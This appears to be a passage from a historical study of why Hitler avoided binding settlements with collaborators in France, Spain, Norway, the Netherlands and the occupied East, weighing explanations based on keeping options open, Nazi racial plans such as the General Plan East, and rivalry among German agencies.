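Spain had offered in June to enter the war in return for territory, weapons, fuel and grain. The US Department of State published the German papers on these talks in *The Spanish Government and the Axis* (1946). In a letter of 22 September, Franco quoted Hitler as willing "to recognize the Spanish claims to Morocco", provided that trade agreements gave Germany a share of the territory's raw materials. Franco welcomed this but objected to Ribbentrop's request for German bases at two Moroccan harbours.

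Hitler sounded far less willing six days later, when he met Count Ciano, the Italian foreign minister. He listed what Spain expected from Germany: between 400,000 and 700,000 tons of grain, all its fuel, equipment for its army, the guns, aircraft and special troops to capture Gibraltar, and all of Morocco and Oran. In return, he said sourly, Spain would promise its friendship. He said Germany had to think hard before taking on such obligations and ruling out other possibilities. He was also afraid that an agreement on Morocco would leak. If the French learned that they were going to lose Morocco whatever happened, they might come to terms with Britain, and Germany would then have to conquer North Africa by way of Spain. He preferred that the French stay in Morocco and defend it.

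This conversation is the best evidence for the first premise, and it also makes that premise more precise. Hitler did talk about closing off other possibilities, but he most feared how the French would react to the news. He could have broken a promise to Spain after the war, but that would not have reversed a French defection in 1940.

On 20 October, as he set out to meet the French and Spanish leaders, Hitler said in private that it would take a "grandiose fraud" to get what he wanted from them. World War Two Daily's *Sunday 20 October 1940* (2016), a day-by-day blog of the war, describes the fraud as a way to get governments to act willingly against their own countries' interests. Historians usually cite a version from the diary of General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, in which the fraud is the only way to reconcile the French, Spanish and Italian claims in Africa. Hitler may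 have been announcing a plan or complaining that nobody could satisfy all three honestly, so the records of the meetings themselves are better evidence.

Hitler saw Laval on 22 October and Franco the next day, at Hendaye on the Spanish border. He told Franco that he could say nothing about the peace until the war was completely over, because one of Germany's opponents would have to pay for it. If Britain collapsed soon, Germany could give France easier terms. If the war dragged on and Britain offered a compromise, Germany would not keep fighting just to spare France. Hitler said he had explained this frankly to Laval and would do the same with Pétain. But he had not been frank about Africa. He told Franco that if the French were told definitely that they would have to leave certain territories, the colonies might desert, perhaps with Vichy's agreement. So he had given Laval a "general formula"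 that named no territory.

At Hendaye Hitler also said that if the French had to give up Tunisia, they would ask for guaranteed access to its raw materials. He called such an arrangement "a fraud", because whoever no longer held the country would, at the proper moment, no longer get the raw materials. He understood that a promise is worth little to someone who has already given up what gave the other side a reason to keep it.

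Hitler met Pétain and Laval at the railway station of Montoire on 24 October. In a courteous conversation, he said he wanted to put relations between the two countries on a new footing, but made no definite proposals. *Pétain houdt de boot af*, a Dutch account of the meeting, reports that he told Pétain France would have to pay reparations but might share in the spoils once Britain was beaten. Pétain pleaded exhaustion and asked for the prisoners back. He agreed in principle to support Germany, but wanted to study the details first. The French had hoped Hitler would guarantee their overseas possessions in return for their willingness to defend them, but he did not.

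Pétain was also keeping his options open. According to the Dutch account, he secretly told Churchill that France would give Germany no bases in Africa. Böhme adds that a French professor, Louis Rougier, was in London at almost the same hour, more or less on Pétain's instructions, to discuss easing the British blockade and ending British attacks on the colonies.

Hitler went on to Florence to persuade Mussolini to accept the new policy, and learned on the way that Italy had just invaded Greece. Mussolini agreed that Germany could sound out the French, but would not drop his own claims, and Hitler again assured him of his support. So within four days Hitler had let Pétain hope to keep Tunisia and told Mussolini that Italy could have it. Ribbentrop then kept making excuses not to meet Laval, because a meeting was bound to create obligations for Germany.

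### What waiting cost

The second premise, that Germany lost little by waiting, is harder to judge. Germany's commanders doubted it. In September and October 1940 the head of the navy, Admiral Erich Raeder, pressed for a new policy towards France, and both the head of the army and the high command's operations staff saw its advantages. Bases in north-west Africa would have allowed German submarines and aircraft to attack the British shipping route around the Cape. In return, Germany would have had to offer France a milder peace, including protection from large losses of territory. Hitler understood the military advantage. But Böhme thinks that he did not want to commit himself while the outcome of the war was open, that he distrusted the French, and that he still hoped for an understanding with Britain, possibly after turning against the Soviet Union.

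Spain never entered the war, but a firm German promise of Morocco would probably not have changed Franco's answer when Germany pressed him in December 1940. That month Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, asked him to let German troops march in on 10 January. Franco refused because he expected Britain to take Spanish Guinea and one of the Canary Islands, and because he was short of about a million tons of food, mostly grain. He had stated his territorial demands openly that summer, so his failure to mention Morocco in December suggests that hunger and the British fleet mattered more to him. In February 1941 Hitler wrote him a long, reproachful letter, saying that Germany had been ready to send grain as soon as Spain entered the war but was fighting for its life and could not make gifts.

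In France, Hitler often got what he wanted without promising anything. After the British attack at Mers-el-Kébir, he let the French navy stay armed to defend itself. On 15 July 1940 he asked for air bases in Morocco in exchange. Pétain replied politely that this went far beyond the armistice and would need political negotiations, and Hitler let the matter drop. Böhme argues that he did so mainly because he thought it more useful to leave the colonies out of the war under Vichy than to give Britain a reason to seize them. Vichy defended Dakar that September for its own reasons, without any assurance about the future of its empire.

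The premise holds best for 1942. Hitler was planning large offensives in Russia and Egypt that summer and thought he could do without French help. Laval said on the radio on 22 June that a German victory was necessary and desirable for France too. Göring summed up German policy in August by saying that Germany should treat France as conquered territory and that collaboration meant the French delivered goods until they could deliver no more. Böhme considers this an accurate description of Hitler's attitude. Laval still kept negotiating because he thought he could at least soften the German demands.

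Waiting did Germany little harm when it wanted food, goods, labour or public order, because it could obtain these by force if it had to, and local officials usually preferred to stay involved. It did more harm when Germany wanted others to fight on its side. Germany never got the bases at Dakar and Bizerte on the terms agreed in 1941, and in November 1942 the French army in North Africa changed sides within days. Nobody can say whether a peace treaty would have kept it loyal. Hitler probably underestimated the harm because he made most of his decisions about France when he expected to win soon.

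### Norway is told to wait

Quisling probably asked for a peace treaty more persistently than anyone else. When he took office as minister-president in February 1942, he called his new government a decisive step towards complete independence. The Germans had intended to give it sovereignty, but in mid-January Hitler decided to keep Terboven and the German civil administration in place. On 13 February Quisling took his plans to Hitler in Berlin. He wanted a treaty that would end the occupation and recognise Norway as a sovereign state, and he wanted Hitler to recall Terboven, with whom he was on bad terms. In return Norway would become Germany's ally, bring back conscription and send troops to fight alongside the Axis.

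Rumours of such a deal had already reached the foreign press. *Plans for Norway*, a wire report from London in October 1941, described an agreement between Terboven and Quisling. The German civil administration would leave after the war if Quisling's party had won enough support, Quisling would become head of state, and a German army would stay until it had trained a Norwegian one. The report came through Stockholm and an anti-Nazi newspaper in London. It also mistook Frits Clausen, the leader of the Danish Nazis, for a Norwegian, so it is weak evidence of a real agreement. But its terms show what a deferred promise to Quisling might have looked like, and even under them Germany would have judged for itself whether he had enough support.

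Hitler rejected Quisling's plans because he wanted no permanent agreement before the end of the war. According to WWII Norge's *August 1942*, a chronology of the occupation, he ordered Terboven on 11 August to control Quisling and maintain order in Norway. The entry does not mention a peace treaty, so it does not show when Hitler postponed one. Terboven's authority and the treaty were closely connected, though, because a treaty on Quisling's terms would have removed Terboven.

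Quisling kept asking, and in April 1943 Hitler promised him that Norway would regain its independence after the war. It is the only such promise Hitler is known to have made to an occupied country. Quisling brought his plans to Berlin for the last time on 28 January 1945, when the Red Army was already on German soil.

The second premise holds almost perfectly for Norway, because Quisling was going to serve Germany whether or not he got a treaty. Vichy could hint that it might move closer to the Americans, but Quisling had no one else to turn to. The exiled Norwegian government regarded him as a traitor, as did most Norwegians.

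### Keeping options open or planning to deceive

A collaborator who was told that a question must wait could not easily tell whether Hitler was undecided or deceiving him. Hitler might already have made a decision he knew the collaborator would object to, and be letting him go on hoping. Hitler's statements to his own people at the time help to distinguish the two, and they vary by country.

In the occupied Soviet territories, Hitler's refusal to commit himself was a deception. He had chosen the final regime by July 1941, at least in outline, and he told his subordinates to hide it by making the occupation look temporary. Ukrainian and Lithuanian nationalists who thought independence was still undecided were mistaken.

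Hitler seems to have been genuinely undecided about Belgium. Böhme reports vague ideas of attaching the Flemish to the Netherlands, and so to Germany, and of using the French-speaking Walloons in some redrawing of northern and eastern France. Hitler had also left the formal status of the Netherlands open, but the Reich commissioner there already had orders to prepare the Dutch for a Nazi system. Mussert could reasonably hope for an important post, but hardly for the independent state he wanted.

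In the summer of 1940 the German interior ministry, on Hitler's instructions, wrote a memorandum that called for moving the French border back to the medieval frontier of the Holy Roman Empire, from the mouth of the Somme past Verdun and Dijon to Geneva. Germans would have replaced the French living north and east of this line. Böhme doubts that Hitler ever committed himself to the plan. But Hitler kept it as a possibility, forbade French refugees to return across the line, and had a German land agency prepare for settlement. The ban soon became unworkable because northern France needed people to bring in the harvest and keep the coal mines running, and by 1941 it had lost most of its practical importance. Hitler never formally lifted it, and he seems to have been willing to let others suffer to keep his option open.

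Hitler was less innocent over Africa. He had twice promised Mussolini his support over Tunisia, and he hid this from the French because he wanted them to go on defending Tunisia. He was probably also misleading Darlan in May 1941 when he spoke of a lenient peace. According to Aglan and colleagues, he imagined France after a peace treaty as a weak and mostly agricultural country that lived off tourism and fashion, a sort of "thickened Switzerland". In April 1942, two weeks before Laval returned to office, he said over dinner that France would spend the next fifty years making up for Versailles. This was dinner conversation rather than policy, and Hitler's ideas about France changed often, but it is hard to find a generous one.

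Norway is the least certain case. Hitler wanted it to become the northernmost province of a Greater Germanic Reich. If he still wanted this in April 1943, he was lying to Quisling. But he may have revised his plans after Stalingrad, when he needed every ally he had, or he may have just said what would satisfy Quisling.

The third step of the explanation therefore needs correcting, because Hitler postponed only those settlements that would have given a defeated country rights against Germany. He absorbed Luxembourg and Alsace-Lorraine at once, and he told Mussolini in June 1940 which French lands Italy could have.

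### The victory that never came

Germany lost the war, so it could not have broken promises that were due only after victory. Nobody can know whether Hitler would have made Norway independent in 1946, and it would be wrong to count his promise as broken. But this also makes it hard to test the explanation that he was waiting for victory to settle matters, because collaborators would have had much the same experience up to 1945 if he had never intended to settle them at all.

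Several times during the war Hitler believed he had all but won, yet he did not become more generous. In the summer of 1940 he took Alsace-Lorraine, asked for the memorandum on the medieval frontier and demanded bases in Morocco. In July 1941, with the Soviet armies apparently collapsing, he spoke of "cutting up the giant cake" and did not properly answer Darlan's request for a treaty. In the summer of 1942 he ignored Laval. This evidence is indirect, but if the prospect of victory had made him more willing to settle, one would expect him to have offered more in at least one of these summers.

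Some obligations also applied during the war, and Germany could have met them without giving up much. The armistice allowed the French government to return to Paris, and Vichy wanted to do so, but Böhme reports that Germany first delayed the move and then prevented it. No battle depended on the move, and Hitler could have decided the matter before the peace conference.

The wartime need for help was the main thing that ever made Hitler offer anything, and victory would have reduced it. By his own reasoning about Tunisian raw materials, the French, the Norwegians and the Dutch would have had even less hold over him after the war. A defender of the explanation could still argue that wartime behaviour is a poor guide to peacetime. Hitler's plans did sometimes give way to practical needs, as the plan for north-eastern France gave way to the need for coal and wheat. A victorious Germany would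 still have needed French industry and Norwegian ports, and might have found local governments cheaper than occupation.

### When Germany would have committed itself

If Hitler avoided commitments because they limited his options and he lost little by waiting, he would have had reason to make them when waiting would hurt Germany, or when a promise ruled out nothing he wanted. The talks with Darlan in May 1941 and the offer of an alliance in November 1942 fit the first case, since Germany urgently needed French help both times. His promise to Mussolini in June 1940 fits the second, since Italy's share was to come out of French territory that Germany did not want.

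If Hitler wanted to avoid commitments before final victory, he would also have preferred small, immediate concessions that he could later take back, and he did. In May 1941 Germany agreed to reduce the occupation costs, which it could raise again, but refused to discuss a peace settlement, which would have been much harder to reopen. He would also have been reluctant to tie himself to particular people. After Laval was dismissed in December 1940, Abetz spent weeks trying to get him reinstated. In February 1941 Hitler told Abetz to stop, because he wanted to be free of certain commitments that German policy had made to Laval.

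Some cases fit this explanation poorly. Even in December 1941, when the army in Libya badly needed the Tunisian supply route, Hitler would not revise the armistice to get it. The east is the worst fit, because final victory became less likely every month after Stalingrad, so the options Hitler was protecting lost value while waiting did more harm. On this explanation he should have offered more and more to anyone who could supply soldiers, especially to Russians, Ukrainians and the Baltic peoples, who were fighting or might have fought against Stalin. He made them almost no political offer until the autumn of 1944, by which time Germany had lost nearly all the land in question.

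## Racial plans for the occupied peoples

Because Hitler would not bargain in the east even when he badly needed soldiers, many historians look for an explanation in his plans for the land. Most collaborators wanted a nation of their own, with its own leaders, but the Nazi leadership's plans for most of their countries ruled this out.

A bargain is possible only if both sides prefer some outcome to having no deal. If a Ukrainian nationalist would settle for nothing less than a Ukrainian state, and Hitler would not tolerate one in any form, there was no such outcome. Germany could then get the nationalist's help only by deceiving him or letting him deceive himself. On this view, Germany would have refused the collaborators outright after winning the war, and would not have sincerely offered them independence during it, however badly it needed their help. The two sides could still have bargained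 over smaller things, such as posts, prisoners and rations.

Nazi racial plans ruled out independence in both the east and the north-west. The Nazis classed most of the inhabitants of the east as inferior and meant to subject, expel or kill them. They regarded the people of the north-west as close relatives of the Germans and meant to absorb them.

### The General Plan East

Days after he became chancellor in 1933, Hitler told his generals that he might use Germany's restored power to conquer living space in the east and Germanize it ruthlessly. In *Nationalsozialistische Europaideologie*, a study of what the Nazis meant by "Europe", Kluke (1955) argues that this remained Hitler's real aim and that his talk of defending the continent against Bolshevism was a means to it.

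The SS began to plan the settlement in detail after the conquest of Poland. Tooze (2026) explains in *Chartbook 453* that Germany had annexed land with millions of non-German inhabitants and had agreed with the Soviet Union and Italy to take in hundreds of thousands of ethnic Germans from the Baltic and South Tyrol. The SS prepared to make room for them by removing all the Jews and most of the Poles. It did not want Polish partners. Władysław Studnicki, a Polish writer who had long favoured an alliance with Germany, proposed in the autumn of 1939 that Poles should raise an army to fight the Soviet Union, but the Germans interned him.

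Himmler gave the planning to Konrad Meyer, a professor of agriculture at the University of Berlin. Meyer's office produced several plans over the next three years, and the SS police headquarters produced a rival one. Historians usually call them all the General Plan East (*Generalplan Ost*). Heinemann (2003), in *Wissenschaft, Planung, Umvolkung*, warns that the shared name makes them sound like a single document, when they differed in area, timetable and method.

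| Date | Planners | Land to be Germanized | What would happen to the inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1940 | Meyer's office | Annexed western Poland | Mass expulsions, which the SS began at once |
| July 1941 | Meyer's office | The same, plus the General Government and regions just east of it | Expulsion |
| November 1941 | SS police headquarters | Poland, the Baltic region, Belarus and part of Ukraine | Removal of 31 million people |
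| June 1942 | Meyer's office | Annexed Poland, the General Government, and parts of the Baltic region, Ukraine and the Leningrad area, within 25 years | Transfer to collective-farm land, forced labour, a drastic reduction of the cities |
| From mid-1942, never finished | Meyer's office | The same, plus all of Estonia and Latvia, Bohemia and Moravia, Alsace-Lorraine and part of Slovenia, within 20 years | Only fragments of the plan survive |

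The text of the November 1941 plan is lost. Historians know about it mainly from comments that Erhard Wetzel, an official in Rosenberg's ministry, wrote in April 1942. He reported that the SS expected to find 45 million people in the area and wanted to move 31 million of them to western Siberia, including at least 80 per cent of the Poles, 75 per cent of the Belarusians and 65 per cent of the western Ukrainians. Heinemann writes that the planners intended to exterminate the 31 million, which goes further than Wetzel's wording. But Germany was already starving its Soviet prisoners and the city of Leningrad, and a deportation on that scale would have killed a very large share of those moved. According to the German teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte, Wetzel also pointed out that the population figures made sense only if the region's five or six million Jews were gone before the evacuation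 started.

Meyer's plan of June 1942 is the best-known version, and the historian Rudawski (2017) counts it among the best preserved. Meyer wanted three large areas of dense German settlement: one around the rivers Memel and Narew, one near Leningrad, and one in the south that included the Crimea. A chain of 36 fortified settlements would connect them to Germany. He calculated that this would take 4.8 million settlers and thought he could find 5.6 million, some of them from the Germanic countries and the Baltic peoples.

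Meyer no longer wanted to drive out all the inhabitants. They would move to land belonging to the Soviet collective farms and even receive some property rights there. But he also expected the population of the Leningrad area to fall by three million, and did not explain how. As Heinemann points out, Meyer wrote nothing about killing or starvation, and the intention becomes clear only when the existing population is compared with the target. This omission helped him after the war, when he presented his work as a theoretical scheme for peacetime reconstruction. The plan was the core of the case against him at Nuremberg, according to the judgment in the Mazal Library, but the judges convicted him only of belonging to the SS.

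The SS carried out little of these plans. Heinemann reports that it expelled about 50,000 Poles from the Zamość region between November 1942 and the summer of 1943, and concentrated ethnic Germans in the Crimea, on the Black Sea and around Zhytomyr in Ukraine. Far fewer people wanted to settle in the east than Meyer had assumed, and the ethnic Germans were soon fleeing the Red Army. Himmler's office officially stopped the planning in the second half of 1943. So the plans are good evidence of what the SS leadership wanted, but they do not explain particular decisions very well. For example, Meyer's July 1941 version reached Himmler about two weeks after the Ukrainian nationalists proclaimed their state, when the Germans were already arresting them.

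### Two governments that Germany had not asked for

The Lithuanians acted first, on 23 June 1941, the day after the German invasion, when the Lithuanian Activist Front announced over the radio in Kaunas that Lithuania was independent again and had a government. The Front wanted Kazys Škirpa, a former envoy to Berlin, as prime minister, but the Germans kept him in Berlin, so Juozas Ambrazevičius, a literary scholar, took the post.

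Lithuania's provisional government lasted six weeks. It restored private property that the Soviets had taken, appointed local officials and drew up rules to segregate the Jews, while Germans and Lithuanian auxiliaries murdered thousands of them in Kaunas. The Germans set up their own civil administration around the government, without recognising it or arresting its ministers. On 5 August the new German commissioner for Lithuania told the ministers that their work was over. He invited them to stay on as advisers, but most declined. In September the Germans banned the Activist Front and sent one of its leaders to Dachau.

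The propaganda ministry had decided much sooner. On 26 June, three days after the announcement in Kaunas, it told German periodicals that no people in the Soviet Union was seeking independence. Kluke, who found the instruction, adds that the ministry also forbade the periodicals to print maps of the region's nationalities.

In Lviv, Bandera's deputy Yaroslav Stetsko proclaimed a Ukrainian state on the evening of 30 June, the day the German army took the city. He promised in the proclamation that the new state would work closely with National Socialist Germany under Hitler's leadership. Two German intelligence officers were in the room. Stetsko read the proclamation over the local radio, and the head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, Metropolitan Andrei Sheptytsky, gave it his blessing. Over the next few days, Germans, the nationalists' militia and local crowds murdered thousands of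 the city's Jews.

On 3 July Ernst Kundt, an official of the General Government, told Bandera in Kraków that the Germans had come to this territory as conquerors, that they had no Ukrainian allies, and that only Hitler could decide whether there would be a Ukrainian state. Bandera refused to withdraw the proclamation. The police took him to Berlin two days later, and Stetsko soon followed. On 1 August Germany attached Lviv and the rest of Galicia to the General Government, which separated the Ukrainians there from those further east.

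At first the police held Bandera and Stetsko quite loosely and let them write petitions, presumably hoping that they would back down and remain useful. This leniency ended in mid-September, when the Germans arrested large numbers of Bandera's followers. In November one of the SS killing units in Ukraine ordered its men to execute members of the movement in secret and pass them off as looters. Bandera and Stetsko spent most of the war in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. In the autumn of 1944 the Germans were again looking for allies against the Red Army, and they released the two men.

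These cases support the racial explanation fairly well. Both groups offered loyalty and armed men, and shared the Germans' hatred of Bolshevism and of Jews. Germany had willing partners in the east and pressing military reasons to accept them, but still turned them away.

According to the war diary of the German high command, Hitler said on 3 March 1941 that Germany would have to set up new states in the territory it conquered, with their own governments, so that it could make peace with them. At the end of that month he was speaking of protectorates in Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic region. He would have controlled them tightly, and he may have meant them only as a stage on the way to German settlement. By the meeting of 16 July he had dropped the idea and wanted to annex much of the land outright. His racial views had not changed since March, but he now thought he was winning and perhaps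 no longer saw why he should put up with even a puppet government.

### Mussert and the Germanic peoples

The Nazis considered the Dutch Germanic, and in May 1940 Hitler wanted to win them over. So he put a civilian, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart, in charge of the Netherlands, with orders to treat the population gently at first. This did not help Mussert, who wanted a Dutch state.

In late August 1940 Mussert sent Hitler a memorandum setting out his plan for an enlarged Dutch state. Under the plan, Hitler would head a league of Germanic peoples and the Netherlands would keep its colonies. The two men met in September, but Hitler made no commitment. In December 1941 Mussert swore a personal oath of loyalty to Hitler as leader of all the Germanic peoples, and two days later Seyss-Inquart made the NSB the only legal party.

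A year later Mussert asked again for a government of his own. Hitler refused, but on 13 December 1942 Seyss-Inquart announced that Hitler had recognised Mussert as "Leader of the Dutch People". The title gave him no ministry and no authority over the German administration. Mussert appointed a circle of advisers that looked like a cabinet, but Seyss-Inquart went on governing. In 1943 Hitler told Mussert that he would never have political control.

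Meanwhile the SS was recruiting Dutchmen. It had started early. According to documents Kluke cites, it issued instructions to screen volunteers in Denmark and Norway on 13 April 1940, four days after German troops landed there. Gottlob Berger, who ran SS recruitment, met Dutch Nazis in Düsseldorf on 13 May, while the Dutch army was still fighting. On 25 May Hitler ordered the creation of a Dutch SS regiment, *Westland*. In September Mussert agreed to set up a Dutch SS inside his party under Henk Feldmeijer, and Feldmeijer's men soon took their direction from Himmler.

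The German historian Hans-Dietrich Loock traced this programme in a 1960 article on the Third Reich's "Greater Germanic policy". According to a later study that draws on his article, in the Italian collection *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, Himmler put Berger's office in charge of recruiting in the Germanic countries on 15 March 1942. He also gave it charge of building up and training the "Germanic SS" there, and of the Germanic youth organisations. By the summer, when Himmler gained the exclusive right to deal with the movements in these countries, Berger already had much of the organisation he needed.

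Himmler wanted Dutchmen, Norwegians and Flemings to think of themselves as members of one Germanic people, and a strong Dutch state would have hindered this. Kluke thinks the conflict was inherent in Nazi ideology. Quisling, Mussert and the Flemish nationalists had learned from the Nazis to put their own nation first, so they wanted to renew their own states before joining something larger. Himmler's men stalled them, pushed them aside and encouraged their rivals. In the Netherlands these rivals were Feldmeijer and Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, a senior NSB man who was much more willing than Mussert to see the country absorbed. By promoting them, the SS weakened the only Dutch party that wanted Germany to win.

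Hitler was less enthusiastic than Himmler about even this limited Germanic brotherhood. He doubted that the SS could turn Dutchmen into Germans. He wanted Germans to settle most of the conquered east, and would admit other Germanic settlers only in numbers small enough to be "digested". In June 1942 the propaganda ministry forbade the German press to report on Dutch settlers in the east. Hitler also thought that a foreign volunteer in the SS had to believe in the Germanic Reich, or he would feel like a traitor to his own people. Berger took a more practical view of French volunteers in February 1944, remarking that no German mother wept when a foreigner fell.

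Kluke's evidence also makes it more likely that Hitler was lying when he promised Quisling independence for Norway in April 1943. In May, Hitler told a gathering of Nazi party leaders that the "rubbish of small states" in Europe had to go as soon as possible, and that only the Germans could organise the continent. However, he did not mention Norway by name, as far as Kluke reports, and he was speaking to people who liked to hear such things.

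Besides their racial plans, the Germans had practical reasons not to put Mussert in charge. His party had won about 8 per cent of the vote in 1935 and had lost ground since, and most of the Dutch despised it. A similar government in Norway, under Quisling, had provoked the teachers and the Lutheran clergy into open resistance within months of taking office in 1942. An occupier with no racial theory might also have refused Mussert power, but it would hardly have needed to recruit his followers away from him or to object to the Netherlands existing after the war.

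### The Czech decision

Germany's intentions towards the Czechs are recorded in a written decision, whereas historians mostly have to infer its intentions towards other partners from speeches, table talk and later behaviour. Germany occupied Bohemia and Moravia in March 1939 and declared them a protectorate. Hitler's decree described the protectorate as autonomous, and the Czechs kept a president, Emil Hácha, and a government that continued to run the ordinary administration. A German governor, the Reich Protector Konstantin von Neurath, supervised both.

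On 9 October 1940 Neurath's deputy, Karl Hermann Frank, told a meeting of officials in Prague what would become of the Czechs. The army's representative there, General Erich Friderici, reported Frank's remarks to the high command six days later. His report survives as the Deputy General of the Armed Forces' *Basic political principles in the Protectorate* (1940). Neurath had considered three solutions:

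- **Partition.** Germans would settle Moravia and confine the Czechs to what was left of Bohemia. Neurath rejected this because there would still be a Czech problem, only a smaller one.
- **Deportation of all Czechs.** He thought that Germany could not do this within a reasonable time.
- **Assimilation.** Germany would absorb about half of the Czechs, those whom it considered valuable on racial or other grounds, partly by dispersing them as workers across the Reich. It would strip the other half of power, "eliminate" them and ship them out of the country by various means.

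Hitler chose assimilation and decided to go on "keeping up the autonomy of the Protectorate on the surface" while Neurath's office carried out the Germanization over several years. Hácha's government was therefore to remain in place while the Germans dissolved the nation it was supposed to represent. The half of the Czechs that Germany meant to get rid of included most intellectuals, because Neurath thought they would never convert and would keep claiming to lead the others. Hácha's ministers came from this same class.

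Prosecutors presented the report at Nuremberg on 14 December 1945 and noted that only four copies seemed to exist. According to the transcript on the French history site PHDN (1945), they described the plan as assimilation for half the Czechs and extermination for the rest. This was probably too definite, since Friderici mentioned expulsion as well as elimination and gave no figures for either. The army cannot have been shocked, because Friderici remarked that his office had always favoured this course.

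In September 1941 Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the SS security police, took over from Neurath, who was officially ill. A few days later he told German officials and party leaders in Prague that the region must one day be entirely German, but that for now he needed quiet so that Czech workers would keep producing for the war. He had already arrested the Czech prime minister, Alois Eliáš, who was in secret contact with the exiles in London. He kept Hácha in office but replaced the government with a more obedient one.

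The Czechs were Slavs, like the Poles, but they had an arms industry that Germany badly needed, and their country jutted deep into the Reich. Neurath's office concluded that half of them were worth absorbing. The SS had no results from a racial examination of the whole population when it heard this figure, so the figure was presumably little more than a guess about how many Czechs Germany could do without.

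### What Nazi nationalism could offer

The British historian Mark Mazower draws a general argument from cases like these in *Hitler's Empire* (2008). By 1940 many Europeans had lost faith in parliaments and the League of Nations, and were prepared to live in a continent that Germany led. Mazower argues that the Nazis could not make use of this willingness because their nationalism was only about Germans and offered other nations nothing. They had no idea of Europe beyond German rule, so they had to rely more and more on force.

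Kluke had reached much the same conclusion half a century earlier. He compared Hitler with Napoleon, who destroyed states but also brought the ideas of the French Revolution to the peoples he conquered. Kluke thought Hitler could not understand a loyalty wider than the nation. In May 1943 Hitler refused to have foreign advisers in Rosenberg's ministry, explaining that a man who worked against his own people had no character, while a man who worked for them was dangerous. This reasoning seems to rule out any acceptable collaborator. He was equally suspicious of home rule because he thought it led to independence. In June 1943 he let propaganda to the eastern peoples continue only on condition that nobody drew the slightest practical consequences from it.

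The argument from race has a weakness. Kluke also looked at a group of Nazi constitutional lawyers who, from 1941, published a journal on the future order of Europe. They were less fixated on Nordic blood than Hitler, and some of them thought that all European peoples except the Jews were racially close enough to belong to the Reich. They promised these peoples freedom in their way of life. But they also attacked the idea of sovereignty, which they thought gave small states a harmful conceit and prevented strong ones from building empires. So even without most of the racial theory, the wish to dominate was enough to lead to a Europe in which only Germany was independent.

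The Nazis did have some things to offer. Hundreds of thousands of non-Germans joined their forces, out of anti-communism, for pay and food, or to escape a prison camp. Germany could also side with Slovaks against Czechs, Croats against Serbs and Flemings against French-speaking Belgians, and the nationalists among them knew it. Mazower's point holds best for nations that stood in Germany's way.

### How far racial rank explains the outcome

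A people's place in the Nazi racial ranking predicts its political position rather badly, which suggests that racial plans did not decide what collaborators received.

| People | How the Nazis ranked them | Political position in 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Danes | Germanic | Their own elected government |
| Norwegians | Germanic | Quisling, under a Reich commissioner |
| Dutch | Germanic | A Reich commissioner and no national government |
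| Estonians and Latvians | Largely fit to be Germanized | Local administrators under German commissioners |
| Lithuanians | Below the other Baltic peoples | Local administrators under German commissioners |
| French | Not Germanic, apart from some regions | The Vichy government |
| Czechs | Slavs, half of them fit to be absorbed | Autonomy in name |
| Slovaks and Croats | Slavs | States of their own, allied to Germany |
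| Ukrainians and Poles | Slavs, to be subjected or removed | No government |

The Nazis gave the Danes, Norwegians and Dutch the same racial rank but governed them under three different arrangements. In 1942 Himmler ordered his planners to Germanize Estonia and Latvia completely but to leave out Lithuania, because he thought less of its population. Heinemann reports this as a racial judgment, yet the Germans gave all three Baltic countries much the same kind of local administration and granted none of them independence.

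Slovakia and Croatia are the most awkward cases for the racial explanation. Their inhabitants were Slavs, though the Croatian leadership claimed descent from the Goths, and Germany recognised both as states while it refused even to discuss a state with the Dutch. Germany may have tolerated the two states only temporarily, as a defender of the racial explanation could argue, but they lasted for years, and during that time their leaders had the recognised state that Mussert never got.

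Some Nazis considered the Bretons a Nordic type. Göring and Werner Best, a senior official in the military administration in Paris, supported the Breton separatists, who held a congress at Pontivy in July 1940. Kluke says the congress backfired, and Aglan and colleagues report that the German military commander later told his staff not to support the separatists. By then Germany was dealing with Vichy, which would not have forgiven the loss of Brittany.

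The Nazis could also change a people's rank when it suited them. They had treated the French-speaking Walloons as inferior to the Flemings. But the Walloon fascist Léon Degrelle led a legion that fought well in Russia, and in January 1943 he announced that his people were really Germanic. Himmler agreed and took the legion into the SS a few months later.

Racial rank is a much better guide to how brutally Germany treated people. In 1940 it sent home its Dutch and Norwegian prisoners of war and most of the Flemish ones, but kept the French and Walloon prisoners. About three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. German troops shot hostages in France, but in Belarus they routinely burned whole villages along with their inhabitants. Jews stood outside the ranking, and Germany set out to murder them in every country it controlled, however it ranked the rest of the population.

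Whether Germany wanted the land seems to have mattered more for political independence. Hitler and Himmler intended to settle Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic region and to annex or absorb the Netherlands, Norway and the Czech lands. A national government would have obstructed these plans, and none of these places got a free one. Neither man had comparable plans for Slovakia or Croatia. Denmark does not fit this pattern well, because Himmler counted it among the Germanic countries, yet it governed itself until 1943.

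Racial plans do not explain Germany's broken bargains in France either. Aglan and her co-authors write that Hitler thought France impossible to Germanize, except for some areas in the north, Alsace-Lorraine and the old kingdom of Burgundy. Himmler did look for Germanic blood in France. He once considered Burgundy as a home for the South Tyroleans, and in 1942 he planned to select suitable French children and raise them as Nazis in Germany, but the plan came to nothing. Since Hitler did not expect to Germanize most of France, he could have signed a peace with a smaller French state without giving up any of his racial aims.

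Hitler was determined that France, which had been the strongest power on the continent, should never be a power again. In March 1942 Goebbels noted in his diary that Germany had to remove French military and political power from Europe for good. He wrote in April, after another conversation with Hitler, that the talk of collaboration was "only meant for the moment".

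## Rivalry among the SS, the Foreign Office, the army and the commissioners

In April 1942 Goebbels dismissed collaboration in his diary, while Abetz was in Paris helping to bring Laval back to power so that collaboration could continue. A French minister who dealt with Abetz could reasonably think that Germany wanted a partner. Some historians treat such contradictions as central to the explanation. They argue that Germany had no single policy towards its collaborators to keep or betray, because several agencies made policy at once and none could bind the others.

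### From *Behemoth* to "working towards the Führer"

Historians call this arrangement polycracy, or rule by many. The idea goes back to *Behemoth*, a 1942 study of the Nazi regime by Franz Neumann, a German labour lawyer in exile. As Hachtmann (2018) summarises it in *Polykratie*, Neumann argued that the Nazi movement, big business, the armed forces and the civil service each had their own rules, administration and courts. They struck informal deals with one another and carried them out with their own staff. Only Hitler's personal authority could make such a deal generally valid.

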